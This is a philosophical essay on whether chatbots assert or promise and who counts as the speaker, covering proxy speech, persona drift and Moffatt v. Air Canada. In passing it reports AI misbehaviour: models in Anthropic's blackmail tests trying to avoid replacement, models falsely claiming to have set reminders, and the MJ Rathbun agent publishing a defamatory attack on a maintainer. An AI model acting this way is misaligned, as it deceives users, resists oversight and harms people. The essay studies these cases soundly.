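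Butlin and Viebahn conclude that current chatbots can't assert. To show why responding to complaints isn't enough, they imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After a certain number of presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users keep track of its accuracy and it responds to their complaints, yet it seems wrong to say that it asserts that the room is at 20 degrees, or that pressing the button punishes it, because it has no interest in being believed. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that having interests probably requires consciousness, or at least caring about something in oneself or one's surroundings. The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* makes a similar demand, that people who assert something in public should stake some of their reputation on it.

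Retraining a model after complaints looks like a more elaborate version of the button. A model's apparent efforts to avoid being replaced, as in Anthropic's blackmail tests, look more like signs of an interest. But they are weak evidence, because a model that had learned from stories about self-preserving machines might behave the same way without caring about anything.

Some human speakers also have no credibility to lose. Nobody can track an anonymous informant's credibility, and a dying witness may no longer care about theirs, but both can make assertions and lie. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that people are generally open to sanction, even if some escape it on occasion. Their condition then distinguishes between kinds of speakers rather than individual utterances. It also draws attention to the company that sells the chatbot, which does lose something when the chatbot proves unreliable,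 and so to the idea that the chatbot speaks on the company's behalf.

### Toddlers and half-assertions

Williams and Bayne think that simply denying that chatbots make assertions leaves too much unexplained. People complain that a chatbot has hallucinated when it invents a court case in answer to a legal question, but not when it invents one for a short story they asked for. So they already distinguish between what a chatbot puts forward as fact and what it makes up on request. Chatbots also ask questions, issue warnings and quote other people, and it is natural to describe these as different speech acts.

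Williams and Bayne count four serious objections to the view that chatbots can make assertions: chatbots don't understand their words, lack beliefs and intentions, can't track what their listeners think, and stand outside the norms of assertion. They answer that each objection shows only a partial lack. A toddler who is asked about her day and answers "zoo!" has some grasp of the word, some sense of what her father wants to know and some ability to take correction, but it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne call what she does *proto-assertion*, which is to assertion roughly what toddling is to walking. They think current chatbots do something comparable, with a different mix of strengths and gaps.

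This also gives Williams and Bayne an answer to the thermometer example. A thermometer can't defend its readings, switch between stating and joking, or represent much beyond the temperature. They expect that if engineers added these abilities one by one, people would become less and less sure that it fell short of being even a proto-asserter.

Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom they quote, doubt that anything can be a speech act "in part, or to some degree". A person has either placed a bet or not. Proto-assertion describes a speaker's abilities more convincingly than it classifies a particular sentence, and Helen Marsh needs to know whether the sentence about her was an assertion. The comparison with children also fails because listeners can't make the same allowances for a chatbot. Adults who hear "zoo!" know a toddler is speaking and adjust for it. But a chatbot writes "Helen Marsh took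 bribes" as fluently as it writes a correct answer, so it can have the same effect as a full speaker even if it has only some of a speaker's abilities.

Cappelen and Dever suspect that the whole debate rests on theories that are "too anthropocentric", because philosophers have built accidental features of human conversation into their definitions. They expect a more abstract notion of saying to fit machines. Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever have neither worked out such a theory nor shown that it would be better than existing ones. That is a fair reply to the general charge, but the charge is stronger against particular conditions for assertion, such as the requirement that speakers work out what is in the listener's mind. Williams and Bayne themselves cite evidence that adults often talk without doing this, and a condition that many ordinary human assertions fail is a poor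 reason for excluding chatbots.

### Chatbots as characters in a game

Another explanation for why talking to a chatbot feels like a conversation is that people are playing along. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) applies the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which a *prop* is an object that determines what players should imagine. If an actor in *Julius Caesar* stabs someone with a banana, the audience should imagine a dagger, regardless of what the banana's grower intended. On this view, a chatbot's text is also a prop, and users imagine that a character has told them something, although literally nobody has.

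Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory points out that people cry at plays without believing in the characters, and that someone typing about her private life might well want her boss to leave. People can also learn real facts through make-believe, as when someone learns where the town of Crotone is by hearing that it is on the arch of the Italian boot. Mallory says people use pocket calculators in the same way, "asking" them sums and trusting the "answers" because the machine is reliable.

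Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in how convincing the game is. Mallory accepts that consequence, but it is hard to reconcile with the evidence of belief-like states inside language models. Mallory also accepts that some people aren't playing at all, such as someone who argues with a bot on Twitter without realising it's a bot. The Philadelphia police were in much the same position.

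Even where fictionalism describes the user correctly, it doesn't make the accusation against Marsh harmless. A resident may know that nobody is behind the screen and still come away believing that Marsh took bribes, because the point of this game is to learn about the world. The resident may then vote against her.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

Promises are easier to test than assertions because a promise is about what will happen later. In *Speech Acts* and a later book, Searle holds that a promise presupposes that the speaker can do the thing promised. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies this condition to chatbots that say things like "I'll remind you tomorrow". An ordinary chatbot runs only when the user writes to it, so it can't send that reminder unless it has a scheduling tool.

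Researchers gave models 293 requests for things such as reminders, alerts and callbacks in five set-ups, one with no tools, one with basic tools such as a clock, and three that added a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to human staff. Four fairly small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, produced 23,440 responses. With no tools and no information about their own limits, these models failed in 45.9% of responses. In 37.2% they made a promise they had no way to keep, and in 8.7% they claimed to have done something they hadn't, such as setting a reminder. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% under the same conditions, mostly because it declined or told users how to get the result themselves.

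The exact rates depend on the requests and on the automatic checker. Just over half of the requests came from templates that the researchers wrote, and these led to failure more often (51.7%) than requests taken from voice-assistant commands (26.2%). The checker was also somewhat too strict. If every response on which it was likely to disagree with human judges counts as a success, the rate of empty promises is still 31.5%, down from 45.9%.

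Telling the small models that they could not act between messages cut their failures to 25.0% when they had no tools. When they had a scheduler, the same kind of information made no difference, and they still sometimes promised a reminder without setting one. A second program that checked the replies and sent bad ones back for rewriting worked better.

People sometimes promise things they turn out to be unable to do, and we don't usually conclude that they never promised. So a chatbot's inability to do what it said it would doesn't show that it can't promise. But the same model can write "I'll remind you at 9" in two products, and the promise can be kept in only one of them because only one deployer installed a scheduler. If anything has taken on an obligation, it seems to be something larger than the model.

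### Knowing the rules and standing by one's words

Norm accounts raise the question of whether models grasp the rules of assertion. One test uses a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described in 1942. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, but it is absurd to assert, because anyone who asserts that it is raining vouches that they believe it. A pupil who reads "It is raining" from a worksheet and then adds "but I don't believe that it is" says nothing absurd.

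Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested this on 12 models with 200 everyday statements, such as "The side gate is closed". They asked whether what a speaker called Robin said made sense. Like people, nearly all the models judged that Moore's sentences made less sense than ordinary ones but more than outright contradictions. Models that reasoned before answering accepted Moore's sentences 53 percentage points more often when Robin was reading the first half aloud. The same change raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 points, so the models were responding to the difference between asserting and reading.

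The models don't seem to have worked this out by thinking about Robin, however. Zheng and colleagues asked each model what Robin would say in various states of mind, and separately which states of mind would lead her to say Moore's sentence. The answers often didn't match. Many models named Moore in their written reasoning and applied a rule about his paradox. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about certain sentences, not as a requirement on anyone who makes an assertion. Philosophy students may do the same, so a model that recalls a rule may still understand it. Every question was about Robin, so the study shows that models can recognise a norm of assertion, but not that the norm binds them when they produce statements of their own.

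Commitment accounts require a speaker to stand by what it has said, so they call for a different test. In one of the three studies in *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models moral dilemmas and recorded their answers on a seven-point scale. They then presented each dilemma again with a false reminder, "Note that your previous answer was X", where X was a position the model had not favoured. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, switched to the planted answer 90% of the time, but only 29% of the time when told that "some people" found X reasonable, so most of the effect came from attributing the answer to the model itself. Given the false reminder, the five models that Wang and Koch class as newer switched much less often than GPT-4o, at rates between 12% and 42%.

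Wang and Koch then returned to the cases where a model had switched. They repeated the planted position and argued for the model's original answer. Seven of the eight models kept the planted position in 26% to 47% of these cases, and the eighth in 86%. How the position had been planted no longer made much difference, so a model didn't keep "its own" answer much more often than a stranger's suggestion. The models only gave ratings, and they might have argued differently in open conversation.

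People with false memories also defend things they never said, but they can check other sources, such as diaries and friends. In these tests, the model's only record of its past was the transcript, which the researchers had written. If standing by one's words makes something a speaker, then what the speaker is depends partly on the transcript, because the model stands by whatever words the transcript attributes to it.

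### Weights, machines, conversations and characters

The model's *weights*, or parameters, are an obvious candidate for the speaker. But the same weights can generate contradictory answers at the same moment in unconnected conversations, so that one customer reads that a fare is refundable and another reads that it isn't. A person who gave both answers would be confused or dishonest, but this is normal operation for a set of weights. The weights also don't usually change during a conversation, so a claim withdrawn in one conversation may reappear in the next.

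A *running instance*, a copy of the model at work on a particular machine, has the opposite problem, because a single conversation can involve several instances. A service may send each message to whichever machine is free, so one instance could make a promise and another could apologize for breaking it. We still wouldn't say that the customer had been talking to two speakers.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to a *thread*, the sequence of processing that a conversation and its stored memory hold together. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains the idea with Amazon's shopping cart, which exists on many machines but is still one cart with particular things in it. Chalmers describes these entities as having *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires*. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief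 if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it has the belief, whether or not it has any experience. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this sidesteps the interesting question of what, if anything, the interaction is like from the inside. The omission may not matter for commitment accounts of assertion, but it does for Butlin and Viebahn's account, because a quasi-desire to be believed may not be enough to make losing credibility bad for the entity that has it.

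The remaining candidate for the speaker is the persona. Murray Shanahan gave an influential early account of such characters, describing language models as role-playing many possible characters at once. In a 2023 paper with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, he illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers the questions and finally reveals, for example, a pencil. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may reveal a different object that fits the same answers, because it had never chosen a particular one. Many current models can write down a choice in their working before they start, so the example no longer applies to every chatbot, but it shows how a character can seem to have made a choice when nothing in the system has.

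Researchers disagree about whether such a character could have a mind of its own. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) defends the possibility against the philosopher Jonathan Birch. Birch regards the characters as projections in the user's mind, partly because several models may take turns producing the same character in one conversation. But a company can also replace the model behind a named assistant without telling anyone, and users will still treat it as the same assistant. If the character is the speaker, then the same speaker can apparently continue after the model producing its words has been replaced.

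### When the character drifts

A character can be the one speaker behind an assistant's replies only if the replies come from that character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the character inside three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model play 275 roles, averaged its internal activity during each one, and compared the averages to find the main ways the roles differed. In all three models, the largest difference was between roles like evaluator or consultant at one end and roles like bard or ghost at the other. The default assistant was near the extreme of the first end. Lu and colleagues call the line from the other roles to the assistant the Assistant Axis.

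They next had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four topics. The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or editing, but moved far from it when the topic was emotional troubles or whether AI systems are self-aware, though nobody had asked them to play a part. Where a reply fell on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message, which accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation.

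Artificially pushing the models further along the axis made the change obvious. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen. After a push away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. If it then recommended a fix as Alex Carter, the advice would seem to rest on experience that nobody has had. The invented witness in the Philadelphia tip is a similar case, although nobody measured where Haiku 4.5 was on any such axis when it wrote the message.

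Drift doesn't prove that a new speaker has taken over. People say things badly out of character when drunk or grieving, and we still hold that the same person said them. The axis measures only distance from the assistant, and roles as different as an angel and a demon are about equally far away. So a reply far from the assistant on the axis might come from another character, from the assistant in an unusual state, or from nothing definite enough to count as either. The models in the study are also older and smaller than the leading assistants of late 2026, which may drift less.

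Still, the results make it hard to maintain that a single character is the speaker of everything an assistant says. We can treat a man as the same speaker whether he is drunk or sober because he has one body and one continuous life, but a persona has neither. If a persona is only a pattern of manner and opinion, a reply that departs far enough from that pattern isn't the persona's, even if it appears under the same name. A developer could use this reasoning to disown any embarrassing output as out of character.

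The thread copes with drift better. It remains the same thread even if the assistant turns into Alex Carter halfway through, and the earlier replies stay on record for the user to point to. But a thread is hard to hold to anything once the conversation is over. Helen Marsh was never in the conversation and may have no way to reach it, and a retraction from one thread would not correct the others. A passenger whose refund is due on Friday needs a debtor that still exists then and has money, so the airline is a much better fit than the thread.

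## Whether the system speaks on behalf of a person or company

Airlines often make promises through check-in staff, printed notices and recorded announcements. If a chatbot's words can count as the airline's in the same way, a passenger waiting for a refund needn't care whether the chatbot itself can promise anything. The airline would be the *principal*, whose speech act it is, and the chatbot its *proxy*, which produces the words on the airline's behalf.

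### Three jobs that one speaker usually does

The sociologist Erving Goffman argued in "Footing" (1979) that the word "speaker" covers several jobs. The *animator* produces the sound or the text. The *author* chooses the sentiments and the words. The *principal* is the one whose position the words express and who is committed to them. A resident who tells a neighbour that Helen Marsh took bribes does all three jobs at once, but different people often do them:

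| | Animator | Author | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press spokesman reading a statement | The spokesman | Whoever drafted it | The company |
| Ghostwritten speech | The politician who delivers it | The ghostwriter | The politician |
| Form letter about an overdraft | The bank's printing system | The employee who wrote the template | The bank |
| Reply from an airline's chatbot | The model and the software that displays its text | The model, if anyone | The airline, if anyone |

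A bank's form letter is the closest comparison to a chatbot's reply. The employee who wrote the template may have left years ago, and a program may have picked the customers who get it. The bank has still written to those customers, even if nobody there knows that a particular letter has gone out. The difference is that a person chose the letter's words and someone approved the rule for sending it, whereas nobody chose the words of the chatbot's reply, unless the model did.

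Words with no human author can still have a principal, the person or company they speak for. A politician can adopt a speech someone else wrote by reading it and deciding to deliver it. Someone who has a chatbot draft an email, reads the draft and sends it adopts the words in the same way. Butlin and Viebahn, who deny that current chatbots can assert anything themselves, discuss using AI systems to produce proxy assertions for people. But a sender who reads and approves an email has chosen what it says. When no person sees the words before delivery, a principal can only have adopted them in advance.

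### Sending a child for flour

*Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel, 2013) coined the term *speech actant*, years before the current chatbots, for anything that originates a message instead of passing on someone else's. A thermometer isn't one, because its designer knows what it will display at any given temperature. A program that gives driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk is one to some extent, since perhaps no human has considered the instructions it produces.

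Nickel thinks it is absurd to hold a computer to a promise, so he divides the author's role in two. The machine supplies the speech act's content and form. The speech act's *force*, which makes it a promise or an assertion, traces back to a person, a company, or nobody.

Nickel's model of a proxy is Lisa, an eight-year-old whose father, Bart, sends her to the store for whole wheat flour. Bart doesn't know the price or the brands, so he leaves the details to her. If someone asks why she bought whole wheat flour, the question goes to Bart. In Nickel's view, a clear proxy relationship shows people where to direct such questions, so the principal, here Bart, has to justify what the proxy said.

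Nickel adds that Bart is responsible "so long as Lisa did her job adequately". But people mostly argue about chatbots that did their jobs badly. If Lisa comes home with rye flour, the storekeeper can still reasonably regard the sale as Bart's. If she tells the storekeeper that Helen Marsh took bribes, hardly anyone would say that Bart had accused Marsh. Lisa stops speaking for her father somewhere between these two cases, but Nickel's example doesn't show where.

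Nickel foresaw the kind of dispute that would follow. A company whose system sells airplane tickets might disown a day's sales because the system had missed a price rise, arguing that the agreements didn't reflect the company's intentions. He expected legal and institutional rules to partly settle when a computer speaks for someone.

### What makes a proxy's words count

In *Proxy Agency* (2017), the philosopher Kirk Ludwig gives a more general theory of how one person's act can be someone else's. He points out that a corporation files for bankruptcy when its lawyers file the papers, and that the United States enters a treaty when the Senate ratifies it. The lawyers' filing is itself the corporation's act, rather than the cause of a further one, because people accept rules under which it counts as the corporation's.

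Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, explains how a spokesperson can speak for someone else through *status functions*, which a thing can perform only because people collectively accept that it has them. A piece of paper, for example, works as a $20 bill only because people treat it as one. A spokesperson's words likewise count as the principal's because the principal and the audience accept an arrangement that gives the words this function. In Ludwig's example, Kevin Lewis read out a statement in 2017 denying that Barack Obama had ordered surveillance of any US citizen, and the denial was Obama's.

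The arrangement has three conditions:

1. *Authorisation.* The principal has appointed the proxy to speak for it.
2. *Scope.* The proxy represents the principal only in certain respects. Someone with a power of attorney to complete the sale of a house can't sell the owner's car.
3. *Recognition.* The audience understands how such arrangements work and knows that this proxy speaks for this principal.

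An airline's chatbot meets these conditions reasonably well when it answers questions about refunds. A general-purpose assistant that accuses Helen Marsh doesn't, because its developer never appointed it to state the company's views on local councillors, and few readers would think it was stating them. The Philadelphia tip clearly fails the third condition, since the police couldn't tell from it that Anthropic was involved.

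A proxy may also need to have intentions. Ludwig describes the spokesperson's position as a *status role*, a status function that its holder can perform only by acting intentionally. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey's account of group assertion, as Leo Townsend summarises it, also requires an authorised spokesperson to have the right intentions. If chatbots have no intentions, they can't be spokespersons on either view.

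A $20 bill has no intentions either, but it counts as money because people accept a rule that it does. People could also accept a rule that a machine's output counts as a company's statement, without treating the machine as anyone's spokesperson. Lotteries already work this way. When a machine draws six numbers that nobody chose, the lottery company has thereby declared them the winning numbers and owes the winner money, because it adopted the result before anyone knew what it would be. Adopting a chatbot's replies in advance is riskier, because they can contain much more than numbers.

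### Two objections and a speeding fine

Williams and Bayne raise two objections to treating chatbots as proxies. The first is that a chatbot usually has no clear principal, whereas everyone can see that Lisa is buying flour for Bart. They cite Freiman's point that an algorithm generates the replies with no direct human involvement, unlike a recorded "Please mind the gap" or a phone reading out a text from someone's brother.

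The lottery suggests that human involvement in the particular message isn't essential. The objection is still a good one for general-purpose assistants, because no one has agreed in advance to treat whatever an assistant produces as their own statement.

Some organisations do undertake to stand behind what their AI systems say. *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022), by Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, proposes that artificial speakers typically perform speech acts as proxies for their human creators. One of their examples is a system that issues traffic fines for a police department. No officer decides to fine a particular driver, but the department implicitly endorses the fines. Williams and Bayne accept that it is clearer in this case whom the system speaks for, but reply that the example covers only systems producing text for an organisation that has adopted an attitude of "blanket endorsement",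 which leaves out most conversations with chatbots.

Their second objection, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn, applies even to the police department. A press officer who reads out a script is only a conduit for the company's assertion. One who answers questions in her own words also makes her own assertions about what the company thinks, and she is answerable if she misreports it. A chatbot improvises, so it looks more like the second press officer. But then it would need understanding, beliefs and answerability, and it was doubt about whether chatbots have these that made it unclear whether they could assert anything. Treating the chatbot as a conduit avoids this problem but ignores how much it contributes. Arora's account, which takes this approach, also counts talking clocks as proxies.

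This is a good argument against regarding the chatbot as a junior press officer, but a weaker one against regarding the airline as the principal. When a press officer misstates the refund policy, she may have to answer to the airline, and the airline may have to answer to the passenger. A chatbot can't answer to the airline, but the passenger only cares whether the airline answers for the mistake.

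### Unforeseen instances

Defenders of the proxy view can say that authorising a kind of speech authorises its instances, including those nobody foresaw. On this view, a company that installs a chatbot to answer refund questions has authorised whatever answers the chatbot gives to them.

Authority to speak for someone usually doesn't depend on their approving each statement. A manager who tells a press officer to deal with reporters hasn't approved any of the sentences that follow. The authority can cover mistakes too. If a police department's system misreads a number plate, the department has fined the wrong driver. Nobody meant to fine her, but she needs the fine to be the department's, since otherwise she would have nobody to appeal to and nobody could cancel it.

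It can be hard to tell whether a statement was authorised, because every statement can be described in several ways. When an airline's AI system mistakenly promises a refund, it is answering a question about fares, which the airline authorised, but it is also contradicting the airline's policy, which the airline would say it never authorised. If a person or company could always choose the narrower description, they could disown every mistake once they noticed it.

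It seems fairer to draw the limits where the audience could have seen them at the time. A passenger can see that the chatbot is there to discuss fares but can't see which of its answers match the policy, so by this test the airline is responsible for the mistaken promise. If the same chatbot volunteered that Helen Marsh took bribes, the passenger could see that the claim had nothing to do with running an airline.

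The reply works less well for a general-purpose assistant. Its authorised kind would be something like "helpful answers to almost anything", which would make the developer the principal of every answer. But the assistant may write one user an essay in favour of a tax and another user an essay against it, and a company that took both positions would have no position on the tax. More plausibly, the developer has authorised an activity without adopting the statements made in it, much as a university employs lecturers without sharing their opinions. The developer can still have duties about what it built and released, but those duties wouldn't make it the one who accused Marsh.

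### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that people who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid full price for flights each way, applied for the reduction within a week and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt and the airline still couldn't agree on a refund.

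Air Canada argued before the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but it didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" wording is therefore his summary of the airline's case, but PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the airline itself said the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

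Rivers treated the case as *negligent misrepresentation*, which means carelessly giving false or misleading information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result. The airline owed its customers reasonable care and hadn't taken it. Rivers found that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a static page. The link to the correct policy didn't excuse the airline, because customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is more reliable than another.

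Rivers ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02. The damages seem to be $20 too low. The two fares in the decision, $794.98 and $845.38, add up to $1,640.36, but Rivers used $1,630.36. Another sum is also $10 off, again at Moffatt's expense. The tribunal ordered the lower amount even though nobody meant to withhold the $20.

Rivers treated the chatbot as something like a notice on the airline's wall, so its words were the airline's own representations and he didn't need a theory of proxies. The claim was about misleading information, so he didn't hold the airline to a promise. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools, and Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision.

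Moffatt v. Air Canada may not have concerned a statement nobody chose. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and Moffatt's conversation took place almost three weeks before ChatGPT was released. The chatbot could have been an older, scripted program, in which case an employee probably wrote the misleading sentence. Rivers's comparison with a static page would apply whether the chatbot was scripted or generative. But it is harder to say what counts as reasonable care when nobody can list a system's answers in advance, and Rivers didn't have to decide that.

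### Apparent authority

Rivers doesn't mention *apparent authority*, a doctrine in the law of agency (the law on people who act for others) that would bear more directly on a chatbot that improvises. Under this doctrine, a principal is bound by what someone does in its name if the other party reasonably believes, based on something the principal said or did, that this person has the authority to do it.

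Suppose a furniture shop privately tells a salesman never to give discounts above 10%. He offers a customer 20% off a sofa, and she accepts. The shop normally has to honour the sale. By putting him on the shop floor with an order book, it led customers to think he could agree prices, and she had no way of knowing about the limit.

The shop had forbidden the 20% discount, but its intentions about it don't matter because the doctrine protects the customer's reasonable reliance on an appearance the shop created. The shop also chose and trained the salesman, and it profits from customers not ringing head office before they buy a sofa. If one side has to bear the cost of his disobedience, there is a good case that it should be the shop.

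The doctrine also sets a limit. A customer couldn't reasonably believe the salesman had the authority if she knew about the 10% rule or if he offered her the sofa for a dollar. So a proxy's apparent authority extends only as far as a reasonable customer would think it does, which is also a sensible way to decide which unforeseen statements an airline is responsible for.

If this reasoning applied to chatbots, a passenger in Moffatt's position could try to hold the airline to the reduced fare as part of the contract, without having to show that it had been careless. The airline's best argument would be that a passenger who followed the link would have had reason to doubt the chatbot. A prominent warning that the chatbot can't make binding offers would strengthen the airline's position, but it would make the chatbot less useful for selling tickets.

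A chatbot may not be an agent in the legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A court that followed it might compare the chatbot to a price tag instead of a salesman. A price tag doesn't need authority to act for the shop, but the shop can still be held responsible for what the tag led customers to believe.

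### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about him (Willison, 2026). *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, by Shambaugh, quotes long passages from the post. The post accused him of prejudice against AI, attributed his decision to insecurity and said he was trying to "protect his little fiefdom". The post also presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised.

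MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people give a model a personality and leave it to work on the internet by itself. Its operator came forward anonymously later that month. According to the operator's statement, which Shambaugh reproduces in a later post, the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The statement does include the words "I did tell it what to say", but they come between two denials, so the operator presumably left out a "not".

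The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. It included the instructions "have strong opinions" and "Don't stand down", but its one firm rule began "Don't be an asshole." The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down was added.

Nobody has been able to check this account. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and posted the attack without direction or approval, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was posing as an agent. He bases this partly on how quickly the long posts appeared and on a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity. He argues that the exact degree of autonomy doesn't change what the episode means for everyone else. He is right about the damage, since he estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. But the degree of autonomy makes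 a large difference to whose attack it was. If the operator ordered it, the operator was its principal, much like the writer of an anonymous letter.

If the more likely version is true, there is no evident principal. The operator authorised the agent, in a sense, by telling it to blog and to respond as it liked. That permission wasn't an endorsement, because the operator didn't undertake to stand behind the agent's posts as the police department does with its system's fines. A post about rejected code was arguably within the agent's job, though a personal attack broke its one firm rule. The condition of recognition fails completely, because readers had no idea who the operator was and the post was written only in MJ Rathbun's name. For the same reason, the operator hadn't given anyone the impression that the agent had authority to speak for them. The companies that made the models are even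 less plausible as principals, since the operator switched between several providers so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing.

People can also adopt a statement as their own after it is made. The operator knew about the post and kept the agent running for six days after it appeared. But when the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator's only reply was "you should act more professional", which sounds more like mild disapproval than adoption.

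HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), a commentary from a German research institute, distinguishes responsibility for a harmful statement from responsibility for running a system that can produce one, and suggests that the latter may fit this case better. The operator's apology, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". The operator apologized for the experiment but didn't say whether Shambaugh was insecure or prejudiced. No person has endorsed or retracted those claims, unless the agent's apology counts. Shambaugh had closed the original request for a similar reason. Matplotlib requires a human contact who can take responsibility for each change, and MJ Rathbun hadn't supplied one.

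## Whether a company can say what none of its members meant

The most likely principal behind a chatbot is a company, and companies sometimes take positions that few or none of their members hold, even when no AI is involved. So if nobody at a developer chose or believed a sentence, that alone doesn't show that the developer didn't say it.

### Three reviewers and two questions

Suppose an AI company will declare its assistant fit for medical questions if, and only if, the answers are accurate enough and the warnings are clear enough. Three reviewers vote:

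| | Accurate enough? | Warnings clear enough? | Fit for medical questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's votes are inconsistent, even though each reviewer's votes are consistent. If the company counts the votes in the last column, it will announce that the assistant is unfit. If it counts the votes on the two premises and then applies its own rule, it will announce that the assistant is fit, although two of the three reviewers disagree. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls this the *discursive dilemma*. A group can follow its members' majority view on every question or keep its own views consistent, but it can't be sure of doing both.

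A group that votes separately on three premises can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. Pettit imagines three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They have agreed to do so if the danger is serious, the protection works and they can bear the loss. Each worker rejects a different premise, so each premise passes by two votes to one, yet all three workers oppose the sacrifice. A chairperson who takes a show of hands on each premise and draws the conclusion from those votes will announce that the company is giving up the rise.

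If the three reviewers answered by tossing coins, the pattern in the table would appear in 6 of the 64 possible sets of answers, or about 9% of the time. The workers' pattern would appear in 6 of 512, or about 1%. Pettit has a better reason for thinking that groups can't avoid the problem, which is that they build up a record of decisions. A political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it votes on other spending, and a majority may favour an increase even if each member's own views are consistent. A party that let all three votes stand would look ridiculous, so it usually has to decide the later vote by its earlier ones.

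Pettit and the philosopher Christian List proved in 2002 that no voting rule escapes the problem entirely. When the questions are logically connected, no rule can do all of these: accept any consistent views the members bring, always produce complete and consistent views for the group, count members equally, and settle every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. List and Pettit would give up the last of these. The group's view on fitness then depends on what members think about accuracy and warnings, so nobody can work it out from their views on fitness alone. They infer that a group can hold a position that isn't the sum of its members' positions. They don't think this requires a mysterious group consciousness, because the members' judgements and the procedure together determine the group's position.

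The inference has critics. Ana could defeat the procedure by voting "No" on accuracy too, contrary to her real opinion. Accuracy would then fail by two votes to one, and the assistant would not be declared fit. If members often vote like this, the group's position results from their bargaining and isn't evidence of a separate mind. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a first empirical test of the dilemma and finds no gap between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It treats the dilemma as a problem of institutional design.

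These objections are stronger against the idea that groups have minds than against the idea that groups make statements. If the company announces that its assistant is fit for medical questions, a patient who relied on the announcement can complain to the company, regardless of what Ana and Ben privately thought or how they voted.

### From the vote to the chatbot's reply

Suppose an airline has approved two rules: passengers get a discount when a close relative dies, and grandparents count as close relatives. Its chatbot tells a passenger whose grandmother has died that she qualifies. Nobody at the airline has considered her case, but the answer follows from the rules it approved. The airline can't reject the answer without dropping one of the rules.

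Nothing a developer's staff have approved implies that Helen Marsh took bribes. The discursive dilemma shows how a company can be committed to a conclusion that nobody in it accepts, but that conclusion must still follow from something the company accepted.

Perhaps training works like a vote. It combines the judgements of many graders and may produce tendencies that no grader would endorse. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that groups and AI systems both tend to combine inputs from different sources and that both need to be rational as a whole to function well. But unlike the chairperson's procedure, which keeps the workers' positions consistent with one another, training doesn't guarantee that a model will give consistent answers.

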